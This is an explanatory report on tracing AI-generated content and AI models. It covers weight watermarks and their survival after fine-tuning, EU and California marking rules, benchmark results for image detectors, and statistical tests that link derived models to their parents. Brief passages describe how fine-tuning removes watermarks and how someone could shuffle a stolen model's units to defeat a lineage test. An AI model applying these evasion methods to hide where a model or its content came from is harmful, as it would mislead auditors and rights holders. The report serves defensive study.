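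For text, one approach is distillation, in which a "teacher" model generates text with an ordinary word-selection watermark and a "student" model trains on that text until it favors the same words without any special decoder. GaussMark instead edits the weights directly, adding a small amount of secret random noise to some of them. Its detector tests whether a passage fits the model better when the weights move in the direction of that noise.

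### Do marks in the weights survive fine-tuning?

People usually modify an open-weight model before using it. They compress it to fit a smaller computer, or fine-tune it by training it further on their own material. In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) asked whether watermarks survive such changes, a property they call durability. They put several watermarks into Llama 2 7B, altered the model, and had it write 100 passages of 200 tokens each.

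The table shows the share of passages in which the detector found the watermark, at a false positive rate of 5 percent. The fine-tuning columns show results after 2,500 steps of training all the weights.

| Watermark | Unaltered model | Compressed to 4 bits | Fine-tuned on math problems | Fine-tuned on web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green words, by distillation | 99% | 98–99% | 55% | 22% |
| Kuditipudi's method, by distillation | 81% | 77–78% | 12% | 10% |
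| GaussMark | 99% | 95–97% | 66% | 29% |
| Unremovable (a fixed preference for certain words) | 98% | 98–99% | 51% | 23% |

Compressing a model hardly weakens its watermark, because compression is meant to preserve the model's behavior. Fine-tuning on ordinary web text left every watermark too weak to rely on, although nobody was trying to remove it. With a detection threshold that flags 5 percent of unmarked text, a 10 percent detection rate is little better than chance.

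Fine-tuning on math weakened the watermark less, partly because the test used news-style text. In a test on math, the watermark had faded more. It seems to disappear first from the kind of writing that the new training covers.

Longer training on watermarked text helps the watermark survive fine-tuning. In a small experiment with GPT-2, an early language model, Gloaguen and colleagues distilled the green-word watermark into the model using about 9 billion tokens instead of the usual 40 million. With the longer training, the detector found 91 percent of passages after fine-tuning on math, instead of 66 percent, and 84 percent after fine-tuning on web text, instead of 73 percent. Training a large model on that many tokens would be expensive, and the GPT-2 results may not hold for large models.

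*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) reports better results with a different design, which alters only the model's last layer. This layer converts the model's internal state into a score for each word. The altered layer contains a set of green lists, and the meaning of the preceding text determines which list's words get higher scores. Passages with similar meanings favor similar words, so the watermark also survives paraphrasing better.

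The OpenStamp detector compares the marked model with the unmarked original. For a text of *T* tokens it computes

LLR = (1/*T*) Σₜ log(*p*ₘ(*x*ₜ) / *p*ₒ(*x*ₜ)),

where *p*ₘ and *p*ₒ are the probabilities that the marked and original models give to token *x*ₜ after the tokens before it. If the mark raises a word's probability from 0.20 to 0.25, that word adds log 1.25, or about 0.22. A word that drops from 0.20 to 0.18 adds about −0.11. The marked model writes more words of the first kind, so its texts have a higher average.

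Bakshi and colleagues then fine-tuned marked versions of Llama 2 7B on a public set of instructions and answers, a common way of turning a raw model into an assistant. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the detector found the OpenStamp watermark in every news passage but in only 70 percent of answers to instructions. Detection of the distilled green-word watermark in those answers fell to 9 percent. This fits the earlier finding that the mark fades first in the kind of text used for fine-tuning, and most of what an assistant writes is text of that kind.

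OpenStamp also has practical drawbacks. The detector must run both models on every text, and its scores do not correspond to fixed probabilities. The typical score of unmarked text varies with its source, so a threshold that avoids false alarms on news may still produce them on poetry. The developer also has to keep the original weights private, because anyone with both versions could work out the mark. Bakshi and colleagues therefore say the method cannot be used for models whose original weights are already public.

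Marking a model's weights needn't make the model much worse. *MarkTune* (2025) strengthens GaussMark by rewarding the model for a clear signal and penalizing it when its writing gets worse, and comes close to the quality of word-selection watermarks. *Can you Finetune your Binoculars?* (2025) reports a marked model that did better on reasoning tests than the original model but was slightly less fluent. The fine-tuning itself could explain some of that improvement.

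Even a durable watermark would establish little about responsibility. Everyone who downloads the model gets the same watermark, so finding it shows that some copy of the model generated the text, but not whose copy. Gloaguen and colleagues also point out that users, who control the model, can make it produce harmful text that carries the real watermark. The developer can't dismiss such text as a forgery, but the watermark isn't evidence that the developer was at fault.

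### What the EU asks of model developers

The marking duty in Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act applies to AI systems, meaning finished products, not to the models inside them. A company that sells an image app built on an open-weight model must therefore mark the app's pictures. The drafters of the code had to decide how much to ask of the model's developer, who may be the only party able to put a mark in the weights.

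The European Commission's *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2025) asked signatories who supplied models to other companies for a firm commitment to "implement relevant marking techniques at the model level". For open-weight models, that meant encoding marks in the weights during training, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *EU AI Act* (2025).

The final code only encourages this. It defines "will" as mandatory for signatories and "encouraged" as recommended but voluntary. Developers of stand-alone models may sign it to show that their marks meet the Act's requirements and so make compliance easier for companies that build on their models. Slaughter and May call this a significant change from the first draft, but note that it matches the Act, whose duties apply only to systems.

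There was also a technical reason to recommend marking rather than require it. At the time of the first draft, published tests suggested that a mark in a language model's weights might not survive a customer's first round of fine-tuning, so a firm duty would have required developers to add marks that they could not expect to last. The drawback of a recommendation is that if a developer ignores it, every company downstream has to add its own marks, and private users are left with none.

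### California's rule for hosts

California's AB 853, which also gives large platforms their provenance duties, regulates websites that distribute models. A site may not knowingly offer for download the code or weights of a generative AI system that fails to place the required disclosures in its output. The rule is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The state's disclosure duties cover images, video and audio, but not text.

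Hosts are a sensible place to intervene because there are few of them and many models. Gloaguen and colleagues report that Hugging Face, the best-known model-sharing site, had almost 200,000 models in early 2025, with over 200 million downloads. A large host is within a regulator's practical reach, unlike most of the people who upload altered models.

The word "knowingly" could weaken the rule considerably. A host can't tell from a file of weights whether the model's pictures will contain a watermark. The host would have to run the model and apply the right detector, which the developer may keep private. A developer might also argue that weights offered together with marking software meet the rule, even though users can run the model without that software.

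A more basic objection is that the rule misses copies people have already downloaded. *AIGI-26* (Ding, Wang et al., 2026), a test of image detectors published in November, used pictures from 16 open-weight generators released in 2025 and 2026, 15 of which the researchers ran on their own computers. Many other people presumably have the same files, which will keep working after January whatever the hosts then require. OpenStamp's approach can't fix this either, because the unmarked originals are already public.

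Defenders of the rule can argue that its coverage should grow because people tend to move to newer models. This is plausible for hobbyists who want the best pictures, but less so for someone planning a fraud, who needs only a model that is good enough and adds no mark.

### Judging content from its natural traces

When content has no mark, passive detection is the only technical option left. Its methods fall roughly into trained classifiers, statistical tests and attribution to a particular generator, though many tools combine them.

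A trained classifier learns from examples. Developers show it many real and AI-made pictures with the right answers, and it adjusts itself until it gives the AI-made ones higher scores. The detector that Ding and colleagues built, MAFDNet, shows what such a program looks for. It removes most of a picture's visible content, for instance by shrinking the picture, enlarging it again and subtracting the result from the original:

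*r* = *x* − Up(Down(*x*)).

Only fine detail remains, and generators tend to leave regularities there that cameras don't. MAFDNet also compares each pixel with its neighbors, compares the red, green and blue channels, and measures how strong coarse and fine patterns are across the whole picture. Removing any one of its five filtered views lowered accuracy by 5 to 7 percentage points, so the evidence seems to be spread over many faint traces.

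A statistical test measures a property chosen in advance. For text, a common choice is how predictable the words are to a language model. If the model gives each token a probability *p*, the average surprise is

*S* = −(1/*T*) Σₜ log *p*(*x*ₜ).

AI text usually has a low *S* because language models mostly generate words to which they assign a high probability. But contracts, recipes and famous quotations are also predictable, so a person who writes in a conventional style may be wrongly flagged. The normal range of *S* differs between kinds of writing, so no single threshold gives the same false positive rate for all of them.

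DIRE, an image test, works on a similar principle. It has an image model reconstruct a picture and measures the error (Lin, Chang and colleagues, 2026, *Retrosynthesis of Synthetic Media for Explainable AI Provenance Forensics*). Models tend to reconstruct AI-made pictures more accurately than photographs.

Attribution means identifying which generator produced a piece of content. Lin and colleagues cite a 2019 finding by Marra and colleagues that each generator of the type then in use left a distinctive pattern in its pictures. Open weights help because an investigator can download a suspected model and produce as many samples as needed to learn its pattern. However, a program that chooses from a fixed list of generators may name the wrong one when the real source isn't on the list. Fine-tuning may also change the pattern. Even a correct attribution identifies only the model, not the person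 who ran it.

Lin and colleagues propose a more verifiable form of attribution for online services that transform a customer's picture. The service subtly alters the picture before transforming it, so that the picture can later be recovered from the output. To check a disputed image, the service recovers the supposed input, runs its generator on it again and compares the new output with the disputed image pixel by pixel. This could give strong evidence, but the service has to prepare the input in advance, so the method depends on the same cooperation as a watermark.

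### How detectors perform on new generators

Detectors often do well on the generators they trained on. *GenShield* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 94.93 percent on a benchmark made up mostly of older systems, such as StyleGAN and DALL-E 2.

Ding and colleagues tested 15 ready-made detectors on 240,540 images, half of them real and half from 26 recent generators. The best detector got 55.4 percent right, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Eleven of the 15 correctly labeled more than 90 percent of the real images, but only because they labeled almost everything real, and none of those eleven caught more than 12 percent of the AI images. A low false positive rate therefore isn't enough to show that a detector works.

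Retraining on a small share of the new images improved accuracy considerably. MAFDNet reached 88.5 percent, and two older designs reached 87.1 percent. One of these, LTD, caught 97.8 percent of the AI images but also flagged 23.6 percent of the real ones. These scores are for generators the detectors had seen in training. When Ding and colleagues tested the retrained detectors on two other collections, which included images from many unfamiliar generators, MAFDNet's accuracy fell to 69.8 and 68.3 percent. LTD wrongly flagged 90 percent of the real images in the first collection.

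The real pictures in those collections also came from different sources, which could explain part of the drop. The researchers developed MAFDNet themselves, so its results are less independent than those for the other detectors.

In *REALIS*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) tried to stop detectors from succeeding just by noticing that real and AI images showed different subjects. They wrote a description of each real photograph and had several generators make pictures from it. Their dataset has 1.43 million images and covers 42 generators. They scored detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random AI picture a higher score than a random real one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

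A detector called RINE scored 0.97 on an older benchmark but 0.44 on the hardest pictures in REALIS, after compression, blurring and other processing. On those pictures, the best ready-made detector designed for the task scored 0.55, and the best one retrained on REALIS scored 0.75. Processing caused detectors both to miss generated images and to flag real ones, but Gushchin and colleagues attribute much of the loss to an increase in false positives. That is worrying for news photographs, which have usually been compressed several times before anyone checks them.

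Some new generators were much easier to detect than others, and the easier ones were not always those a detector had trained on. A good AUC also didn't guarantee a useful verdict. One detector's scores ranked pictures from a version of the FLUX model well, with an AUC of about 0.92, but its default threshold was in the wrong place, so it caught only 35 percent of them.

Asking a general-purpose AI model whether a picture is real was unreliable too. Gushchin and colleagues tested 18 open-weight models that can read images. The median AUC was 0.63 on the hard pictures and 0.54 after processing, although the best model still reached 0.62 then. They didn't test the strongest commercial models, which may do better.

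There is less evidence about video. One of the two outside collections that Ding and colleagues used includes images from the video generators Sora and Wan 2.2. The seven retrained detectors with published results classified between 59 and 72 percent of these images correctly. The detectors examine single images, so they don't use motion or sound. The results for pictures also can't be assumed to hold for text, because a short message gives a detector a few dozen words instead of hundreds of thousands of pixels.

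### When most alarms are false

As with watermark detection, the value of a passive detector depends on how much of the content it checks is AI-made. Suppose a school or platform checks 10,000 items, of which 100 are AI-made, with a detector that catches 95 percent of the AI-made items and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It will correctly flag 95 items and wrongly flag 99 of the 9,900 human-made ones, so slightly more than half of its flags will be false.

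In general, if π is the share of AI-made items, *d* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* its false positive rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*).

The table applies this to the same 10,000 items, using the error rates that Ding and colleagues measured for MAFDNet after retraining.

| Detector | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
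|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 95% | 1% | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| MAFDNet, familiar generators | 87.3% | 10.3% | 87 | 1,020 | 8% |
| MAFDNet, first outside collection | 65.3% | 25.7% | 65 | 2,544 | 2.5% |
| MAFDNet, second outside collection | 84.0% | 47.4% | 84 | 4,693 | 1.8% |

A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more AI images. False alarms also make up a smaller share of all alarms when AI content is common. If 5,000 of the 10,000 items were AI-made, the first detector would give 4,750 correct alarms and 50 false ones. A fact-checker who examines only pictures that already look suspicious is closer to this situation than a school that scans every essay.

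A second detector can help if its errors are unrelated to the first one's. In that case, running an equally accurate detector on the 194 flagged items would leave about 90 correct alarms and one false alarm. In practice the errors probably overlap, since many detectors are trained on similar data and several may misclassify the same heavily compressed photograph.

### Why the EU left detection optional

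According to Cooley, the first draft of the EU code also suggested that some model developers' detectors should recognize unmarked synthetic content as well as watermarks. The final code makes this optional because, as Slaughter and May report, the drafters did not think forensic methods could yet meet the Act's quality requirements. Those requirements include reliability, and false positive rates of 10 to 47 percent on real images support the drafters' doubts.

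Detection from natural traces is also an awkward thing to require of providers. A company that adds a watermark can measure how often its detector fails and improve the watermark if the result is poor. It has much less control over natural traces, which Fritz expects to become harder to detect as models improve.

Detector developers reply that these benchmarks mostly reflect the age of the training data. Ding and colleagues partly agree, since several designs that performed at chance improved by more than 30 percentage points after retraining. With suitable training, the drop on newer generators can be small. In *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026), the FOX detector averaged an AUC of 0.961 across 33 generators and 0.934 on the 14 newest. A rival trained on the same images fell further, from 0.915 to 0.856.

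On this view, a detector should be a service that its makers keep updating, much like antivirus software. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes one such system and tests it on pictures from 21 generators. Its AUC was 0.997 even on Adobe's Firefly Image 2, one of the generators on which it scored lowest. But the test set includes DF-GAN and GALIP, two older generators that Gushchin and colleagues left out of REALIS because detectors identified their images almost perfectly. High scores on this set therefore don't show how well the system would detect images from the newest models.

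Developers can also prepare detectors for generators they haven't seen. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) attributes poor results to training data that covers too little of what generators can produce. Its method uses the detector's mistakes to steer an image model toward realistic pictures that are hard for the detector to classify, then trains the detector on them. This improved results on several benchmarks, although the method has so far been used with only one image model.

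Even with updates, detectors take time to learn a new generator's traces, and a fake about an election or a war can do its damage within hours. Detectors may never learn the traces of some open-weight models. If someone fine-tunes a model at home and never publishes it, detector makers can train only on the pictures that person chooses to post.

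## Tracing where a model came from

Watermarks and detectors can at best connect content to a model. That model may be an altered copy of another, because most developers of open-weight language models start from someone else's model. If auditors find a flaw in a base model, they need to know which models descend from it. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) notes that attack prompts developed on a base model work better against its fine-tuned versions than prompts developed on unrelated models do. Companies that release models under restrictive licenses also want to know who is building on them.

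*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived if its developer took another model's weights and trained them further, compressed them or merged them with others. Using the same architecture or code isn't enough.

### Model cards, licenses and declared parents

A model card is a page on which developers describe a model's abilities, limits and origins. On Hugging Face, uploaders can also add tags that name the license, the training datasets and the base model, but the site doesn't check whether the tags are accurate.

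Almost every popular model has a card, but many cards have lacked information about training. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found that 99.6 percent had a card and 85 percent had an explicit license. In an earlier sample of 500 cards, *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) found that nearly 68 percent gave no information about the training data and about 85 percent omitted the training process.

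Coverage is lower across the whole site. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted 1,922,385 models and found a declared base model for 29.6 percent and a declared training dataset for 7.1 percent. Some models have no base model to declare because their developers trained them from scratch. The same study found no license file for 93.4 percent of a set of 6,664 models. Some of these may still have been licensed, because developers can name a license in a tag without including its text.

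Standard forms don't solve the problem by themselves. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a model's components and documentation. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) examined about 97,500 of these lists, generated from Hugging Face repositories. Every list had the required fields, but the fields for limitations, responsible use and environmental impact were often weak or empty.

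Accuracy is harder to measure than completeness because checking a declared parent requires independent evidence. Ritch (2026), in *Spanner*, compared models' weights with those of their declared parents in 101 cases. In two cases, the model and its declared parent looked unrelated. In several others, the declared parent was a relative, but a different model was a much closer match. For example, eight models listed Qwen3-1.7B as their parent, but their weights typically differed from it by 9.5 percent and from Qwen3-1.7B-Base, an earlier stage of the same model, by only 0.09 percent. Ritch does not go as far as calling these listings wrong. The audit covered a selected group of model families, so two contradictions in 101 cases is not an error rate for the whole site.

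A more serious false claim came to light in June 2024, when outsiders showed that a project called Llama3-V was substantially copied from another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) recounts the case and describes such investigations as ad hoc, because each depended on someone with the right skills having free time.

### What a signed model file proves

Developers can sign model files much as C2PA tools sign pictures. Under OpenSSF Model Signing, an open standard, the signing software hashes every file in the model's directory and signs the list of hashes. Checking the signature protects users if an attacker replaces the weights on a download site.

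NVIDIA signs all the models it publishes in its own catalog, according to *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026). Users are further behind in adopting signing. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that companies running models on their servers still have to set up the signature check at download by hand.

A signature doesn't prove where a model came from. A firm that copies a rival's weights can sign them with its own key, and the signature will be valid. Compressing the weights, for instance to 4 bits each, also changes the files, so the developer's signature no longer matches them. Whoever compressed the model can sign the new files, but users then have to take that person's word that the files came from the original model.

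Comparing weights can supply a missing link between two models. Bin Adil and Aamir sampled weights from a 4-bit version of Mistral 7B and compared them with the original. The similarity was 0.998, on a scale where 1 means the weights are proportional, compared with 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape.

### Shuffled copies as a comparison group

A similarity score is hard to interpret without knowing how similar unrelated models tend to be. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) shows how to generate such a comparison group from the model itself.

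Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, small calculating elements with their own weights. Before training, the developer's software gives every unit random weights, and every order of the units is equally likely. The usual training methods treat all units alike, whatever their position, so a different starting order would have produced the same trained units in that different order.

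Anyone can make a shuffled copy of a finished model by reordering the units in a layer and rearranging their connections to match. The copy gives the same answers as the original, and training was just as likely to produce it. Making a copy takes almost no computing, whereas training a second model from scratch could cost millions of dollars.

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights but leaves each unit in its place. If model B descends from model A, each unit in B should therefore resemble the unit in the same position in A. Shuffling A's units destroys this correspondence. If B is unrelated to A, the correspondence never existed, so the original A should be no closer to B than its shuffled copies are.

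The test measures the similarity between B and the original A, then between B and each of *T* shuffled copies of A. If *k* copies are at least as similar to B as the original is, the p-value is

*p* = (1 + *k*)/(*T* + 1).

The p-value is the original's rank among all *T* + 1 versions, divided by *T* + 1. If the models are unrelated, every rank is equally likely, so the probability of a p-value of 0.01 or less is at most 1 percent.

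Suppose each model has three hidden units with one weight each. Model A has the weights 0.9, −0.4 and 0.2. Model B, which a developer fine-tuned from A, has 0.8, −0.5 and 0.3. Model C, which another developer trained independently, has 0.1, 0.6 and −0.5. Three units have six possible orders, so the test can include them all. The table gives the distance from each ordering of A's units to B and to C, calculated as the sum of the squared differences between weights in the same position.

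| Order of A's weights | Distance to B | Distance to C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, −0.4, 0.2 (original) | 0.03 | 2.13 |
| 0.9, 0.2, −0.4 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| −0.4, 0.9, 0.2 | 3.41 | 0.83 |
| −0.4, 0.2, 0.9 | 2.29 | 2.37 |
| 0.2, 0.9, −0.4 | 2.81 | 0.11 |
| 0.2, −0.4, 0.9 | 0.73 | 2.97 |

The original order is the closest of the six to B, which gives a p-value of 1/6, or 0.17. It is the fourth closest to C, which gives a p-value of 4/6, or 0.67. Even the fine-tuned model's result isn't convincing here, because the original order would rank first one time in six for an unrelated model. Real models have so many units that the number of possible orders is practically unlimited, so only the number of orders the tester tries limits how small the p-value can be. Zhu and colleagues used 99 shuffled copies in one version of the test, so its smallest possible p-value was 0.01.

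That isn't small enough for searching a large site, because an auditor who compared one model with 100,000 unrelated ones would get about 1,000 false matches at a p-value threshold of 0.01. Zhu and colleagues therefore devised a faster version that doesn't need the copies. For each layer, it pairs every unit in one model with a unit in the other so that the pairs are as similar as possible overall. It then checks whether paired units tend to have the same position in both models. For unrelated models the pairing is random, and statisticians know how often a random pairing shows a given degree of agreement.

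The results from different layers can then be combined with a standard formula, Fisher's method. With *L* layers whose p-values are *p*₁ to *p*_L, the test computes

*X* = −2 Σ log *p*ₗ

and compares it with the values expected for unrelated models. Weak evidence in many layers can add up. If each of 32 layers had an unremarkable p-value of 0.1, the combined p-value would be about 1 in 60 million.

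Zhu and colleagues tried the tests on 21 public models with the same architecture as Llama 7B, an open-weight model from Meta. The tests identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs. For these pairs, the faster version gave p-values below about 10⁻³⁰⁷, too small for the computer to represent. It worked even for Llemma, a mathematics model trained on 750 billion more tokens than its Llama 2 ancestor. Comparing the models' outputs was less reliable. By a standard measure, the outputs of CodeLlama, a descendant of Llama 2, were further from Llama 2's than those of two unrelated models were.

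The p-value is valid regardless of the models' training data, and it requires assumptions about only one of the models. A developer can therefore trust a positive result without trusting the maker of the suspect model. A negative result is easier to manipulate, because someone can fine-tune a stolen model and then shuffle its hidden units so that it works just as well but looks unrelated in this test.

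### A second test for altered models

Zhu and colleagues designed a second test to withstand this trick. In many language models, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, called the gate and up weights. Anyone who moves a unit must move both sets together, or the model stops working properly.

The test runs text through both models and pairs up their units twice, once using the signals from the gate weights and once using those from the up weights. If the models are related, the two pairings should largely agree, even if somebody has shuffled the units. For example, if a thief moved unit 5 to position 900, both pairings would match the original's unit 5 with the copy's unit 900. In unrelated models, the pairings should agree only by chance.

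Aligning the units first also lets the test compare models of different sizes, because the alignment can leave some units unmatched. This test lacks the first test's mathematical guarantee, and its result isn't an exact p-value, though it behaved like one in practice. Results for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, and results for all 69 related pairs were practically zero. When Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same data with different random starting weights and data order, the test didn't classify them as related.

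To imitate a determined thief, researchers took Vicuna, a descendant of Llama 2, and retrained one block of hidden units from scratch until it copied the original block's behavior. They repeated this for each of the model's 32 layers. The test still found the connection to Llama 2 every time, even in the retrained block.

The test can also show which parts of two models are related. Meta made its Llama 3.2 3B model by cutting down Llama 3.1 8B, and the test identified which layers of the larger model Meta had kept. In the first layer, the 8,192 units Meta kept appeared to be spread across the original 14,336.

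No weight test handles every alteration. Ritch's method compares models across different architectures and vocabularies. It nearly always detected fine-tuned models but missed the connection between Llama 3.1 8B and the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, which Zhu and colleagues had found. Meta made the 1B model by cutting down the 8B model and then training it extensively. Ritch didn't test the method against anyone trying to hide a model's origin.

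Models with several parents need another kind of analysis. Hobbyists often merge models by averaging their weights in chosen proportions. Bin Adil and Aamir treat the merged weights as a mixture and solve for the proportions that fit best. In one case where the creator had published the proportions, their estimates were within 0.011 of the true values.

### Judging a model by its answers

Companies often run models on their own servers and let customers see only the outputs. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test for this situation. The tester sends the same random prompts to the suspect model and its possible parent and counts how often their replies start with the same token. The prompts avoid phrases such as "To be or not to", which nearly every model would continue the same way.

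Unrelated models also agree some of the time, so the tester repeats the comparison with control models that are clearly not the suspect's ancestors. The suspect counts as derived only if it agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with every control. Suppose that over 1,000 prompts it agrees with the possible parent 62 percent of the time and with the closest control 50 percent. The difference is 5.4 standard deviations, far more than chance would explain.

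This p-value has a narrower meaning than the one from the shuffling test, because it shows that the two models are unusually similar but not why. Two medical models trained independently on the same textbooks might agree more with each other than with any general-purpose control. The test can also miss a real relationship if one model has been heavily fine-tuned or if a control model secretly descends from the same parent.

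On two collections with over 600 models in total, 90 to 95 percent of the relationships the test reported were real, and it found 80 to 90 percent of all the real relationships. These are good results for a method that needs only answers to prompts, but 5 to 10 of every 100 accusations based on it would be false. Nikolić and colleagues also assumed that nobody was trying to evade the test.

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, July 2026) uses multiple-choice questions to test whether a suspect model came from an original model. It starts with 3,000 questions and looks for ones that the original gets wrong in a distinctive way. The original must confidently choose the same wrong answer even when the options are reordered, and an unrelated model must rarely choose it. Correct answers are less useful because many good models share them. The tester then gives the suspect the best 40 questions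 and counts how often it makes the same mistakes. In one illustration, a related model matched 39 of the original's 40 answers, while an unrelated model matched 10.

Zhang and colleagues tested Stemma on 770 pairs drawn from 56 models. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of unrelated pairs, it found 87.8 percent of the 98 related ones. That is about 86 correct matches and 7 false ones. Nikolić's test did little better than chance on these pairs, mainly because many of the original and suspect models received prompts in different formats. When all the models received plain prompts, Nikolić's test ranked the pairs slightly better than Stemma, with an AUC of 0.988 against 0.965, but Stemma still found more related pairs at the strict threshold. Its developers warn against using a score as the sole basis for attribution or enforcement.

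### Traces of training order

The most precise evidence from outputs comes from the order of a model's training data. Language models remember recent training examples slightly better than earlier ones. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to test whether one model descends from another. The tester measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each of the original model's training examples, then checks whether it tends to be higher for examples that came later in the original's training.

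Developers usually shuffle their data at random before training. An unrelated model may have trained on the same documents, but it is independent of that particular shuffle. The p-value is therefore exact, as in the first weight test, and similar training data can't cause a false accusation.

The effect is very small, with correlations between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test may need many examples. Reaching a p-value of 1 in 100 million would take about 3,150 examples at a correlation of 0.1 and about 315,000 at 0.01. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested over 40 fine-tuned versions of the open-weight models Pythia and OLMo, and got a p-value of about 1 in 100 million or less in all but six cases. Three of the weakest results came from models that fine-tuning had made much worse at predicting ordinary text, so hiding the connection meant losing quality.

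The test also exposed an error in an attached record. The documentation for one Pythia model states that its developers trained it on deduplicated data, but the traces of training order strongly suggest that they used the version with duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰).

Kuditipudi and colleagues also tried to identify a model from its text alone. One method looks for phrases that the text shares with different parts of the training data, and it needs several hundred thousand tokens. Another retrains the last part of the original model on reshuffled data and checks whether the text fits the original better than the retrained versions. The second method worked with a few hundred tokens in experiments on very small models, but fine-tuning weakened it, and retraining a large model would be expensive.

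All these tests need the training data in its original order. Many companies won't publish that because of competition or copyright concerns. They can run the tests privately, but outsiders then have to trust the results. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest releasing the order of a harmless part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

### Why distillation escapes a weight test

In distillation, a student model learns only from its teacher's outputs, so it may gain much of the teacher's ability without any of its weights. A weight test then correctly shows that the two are unrelated, even if the teacher's owner had forbidden distillation. Zhu and colleagues define models as independent if they started from separate random weights, so a student and its teacher count as independent. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) presents another weight test that treats distilled models as unrelated to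 their teachers.

Students often start from a third party's open-weight model instead of random weights. A weight test can then link the student to that model, but still not to the teacher. Ritch measured this with a distance that can't exceed about 1.571. The median distance between students and their starting models was 0.478. Between students and their teachers it was 1.568, the same as for unrelated models.

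The tests therefore disagree about what it means for one model to come from another.

| Test | What the tester needs | What counts as related | A distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, first test | Weights of both models, with the same architecture | Shared starting weights | Unrelated |
| Zhu and colleagues, second test | Weights of both models | Shared weights, even in a single layer | Unrelated |
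| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers from both models and the controls | Unusually similar answers | Could match if it imitates the teacher closely |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | Answers or probabilities from the suspect, and the original's ordered training data | Any dependence on the original's training run | Related in principle, but not among the models tested |
| Stemma | Answers from the suspect and probabilities from the original | Same family, including distilled versions | Related |

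Output tests can in principle detect distillation, but there is little evidence that they do so reliably. Ritch also applied an older output test, PhyloLM, to seven distilled models. The distilled models were no closer to their teachers (median distance 0.987) than the models they had started from were (0.796). Stemma's related pairs include distilled models, but its main result doesn't separate them from fine-tuned and compressed ones. Models can also give similar answers for reasons other than distillation. In the PhyloLM comparison, unrelated models from the same company were closer to each other than unrelated models from different companies.

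Most of these tests also can't show which model came first, because the distance from A to B is the same as from B to A. Two related models could be parent and child in either order, or siblings. Release records can help, since a signed and time-stamped file would show that a company already had a model on a certain date, which a comparison of weights can't establish.

### Miqu and Pangu

In early 2024 a leaked 70-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral appeared online under the name Miqu. Zhu and colleagues compared its weights with those of Llama 2 70B, which has the same architecture, and again obtained a p-value too small for the computer to represent. Two other models of the same architecture gave unremarkable p-values of 0.571 and 0.539.

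This was a favorable case for a lineage test. The leaked weights were public, the architectures matched, and nobody seems to have disguised the model. Zhu and colleagues also cite a 2024 statement about Miqu by Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, so the evidence for the connection didn't come from the test alone. The p-value rules out coincidence, but it doesn't identify who leaked the model.

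The dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE was much harder to settle. Huawei released the model on June 30, 2025, and on July 4 a group called HonestAGI accused the company of building it from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) set out the group's evidence in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*. For each layer, they measured how widely the weights in four parts of the model's attention mechanism were spread around their average. This gave four curves across the layers, which they compared with those of other models.

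The correlations between Pangu and Qwen were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs among the 12 models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Pangu is a "mixture of experts", which divides part of each layer into several specialized networks, and Qwen2.5-14B isn't. Yoon and colleagues argued that Huawei had converted Qwen2.5-14B into a mixture of experts and then continued training it. They pointed to an earlier Qwen model that its developers had openly converted in this way, and its curves still resembled those of the original.

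Huawei's research division, Noah's Ark Lab, rejected the accusation on July 5. According to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025), the lab said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and contained important innovations of its own. The Decoder reported that the lab also said it had trained the model from scratch on Huawei's Ascend chips.

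The accusers had other evidence too. zhangxinyue (2025) reported that Huawei's published code still contained an Alibaba copyright notice for Qwen. Huawei replied that the team had referenced other open-source code in line with the relevant standards, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. The notice suggests that Huawei reused code, which it didn't deny, but reusing code doesn't make a model a derivative of Qwen. ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025) reports that a former employee also claimed Pangu reused elements of Qwen.

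A correlation of 0.927 is suspicious, but nobody had shown how often unrelated models would score that high, and 12 models are a small comparison group. Some pairs within the Qwen family reached about 0.9, and Yoon and colleagues attributed the range of scores in that family to natural variation. HonestAGI's analysis then disappeared from GitHub, which made it harder for others to check. The evidence justified further investigation, but the accusation remains contested.

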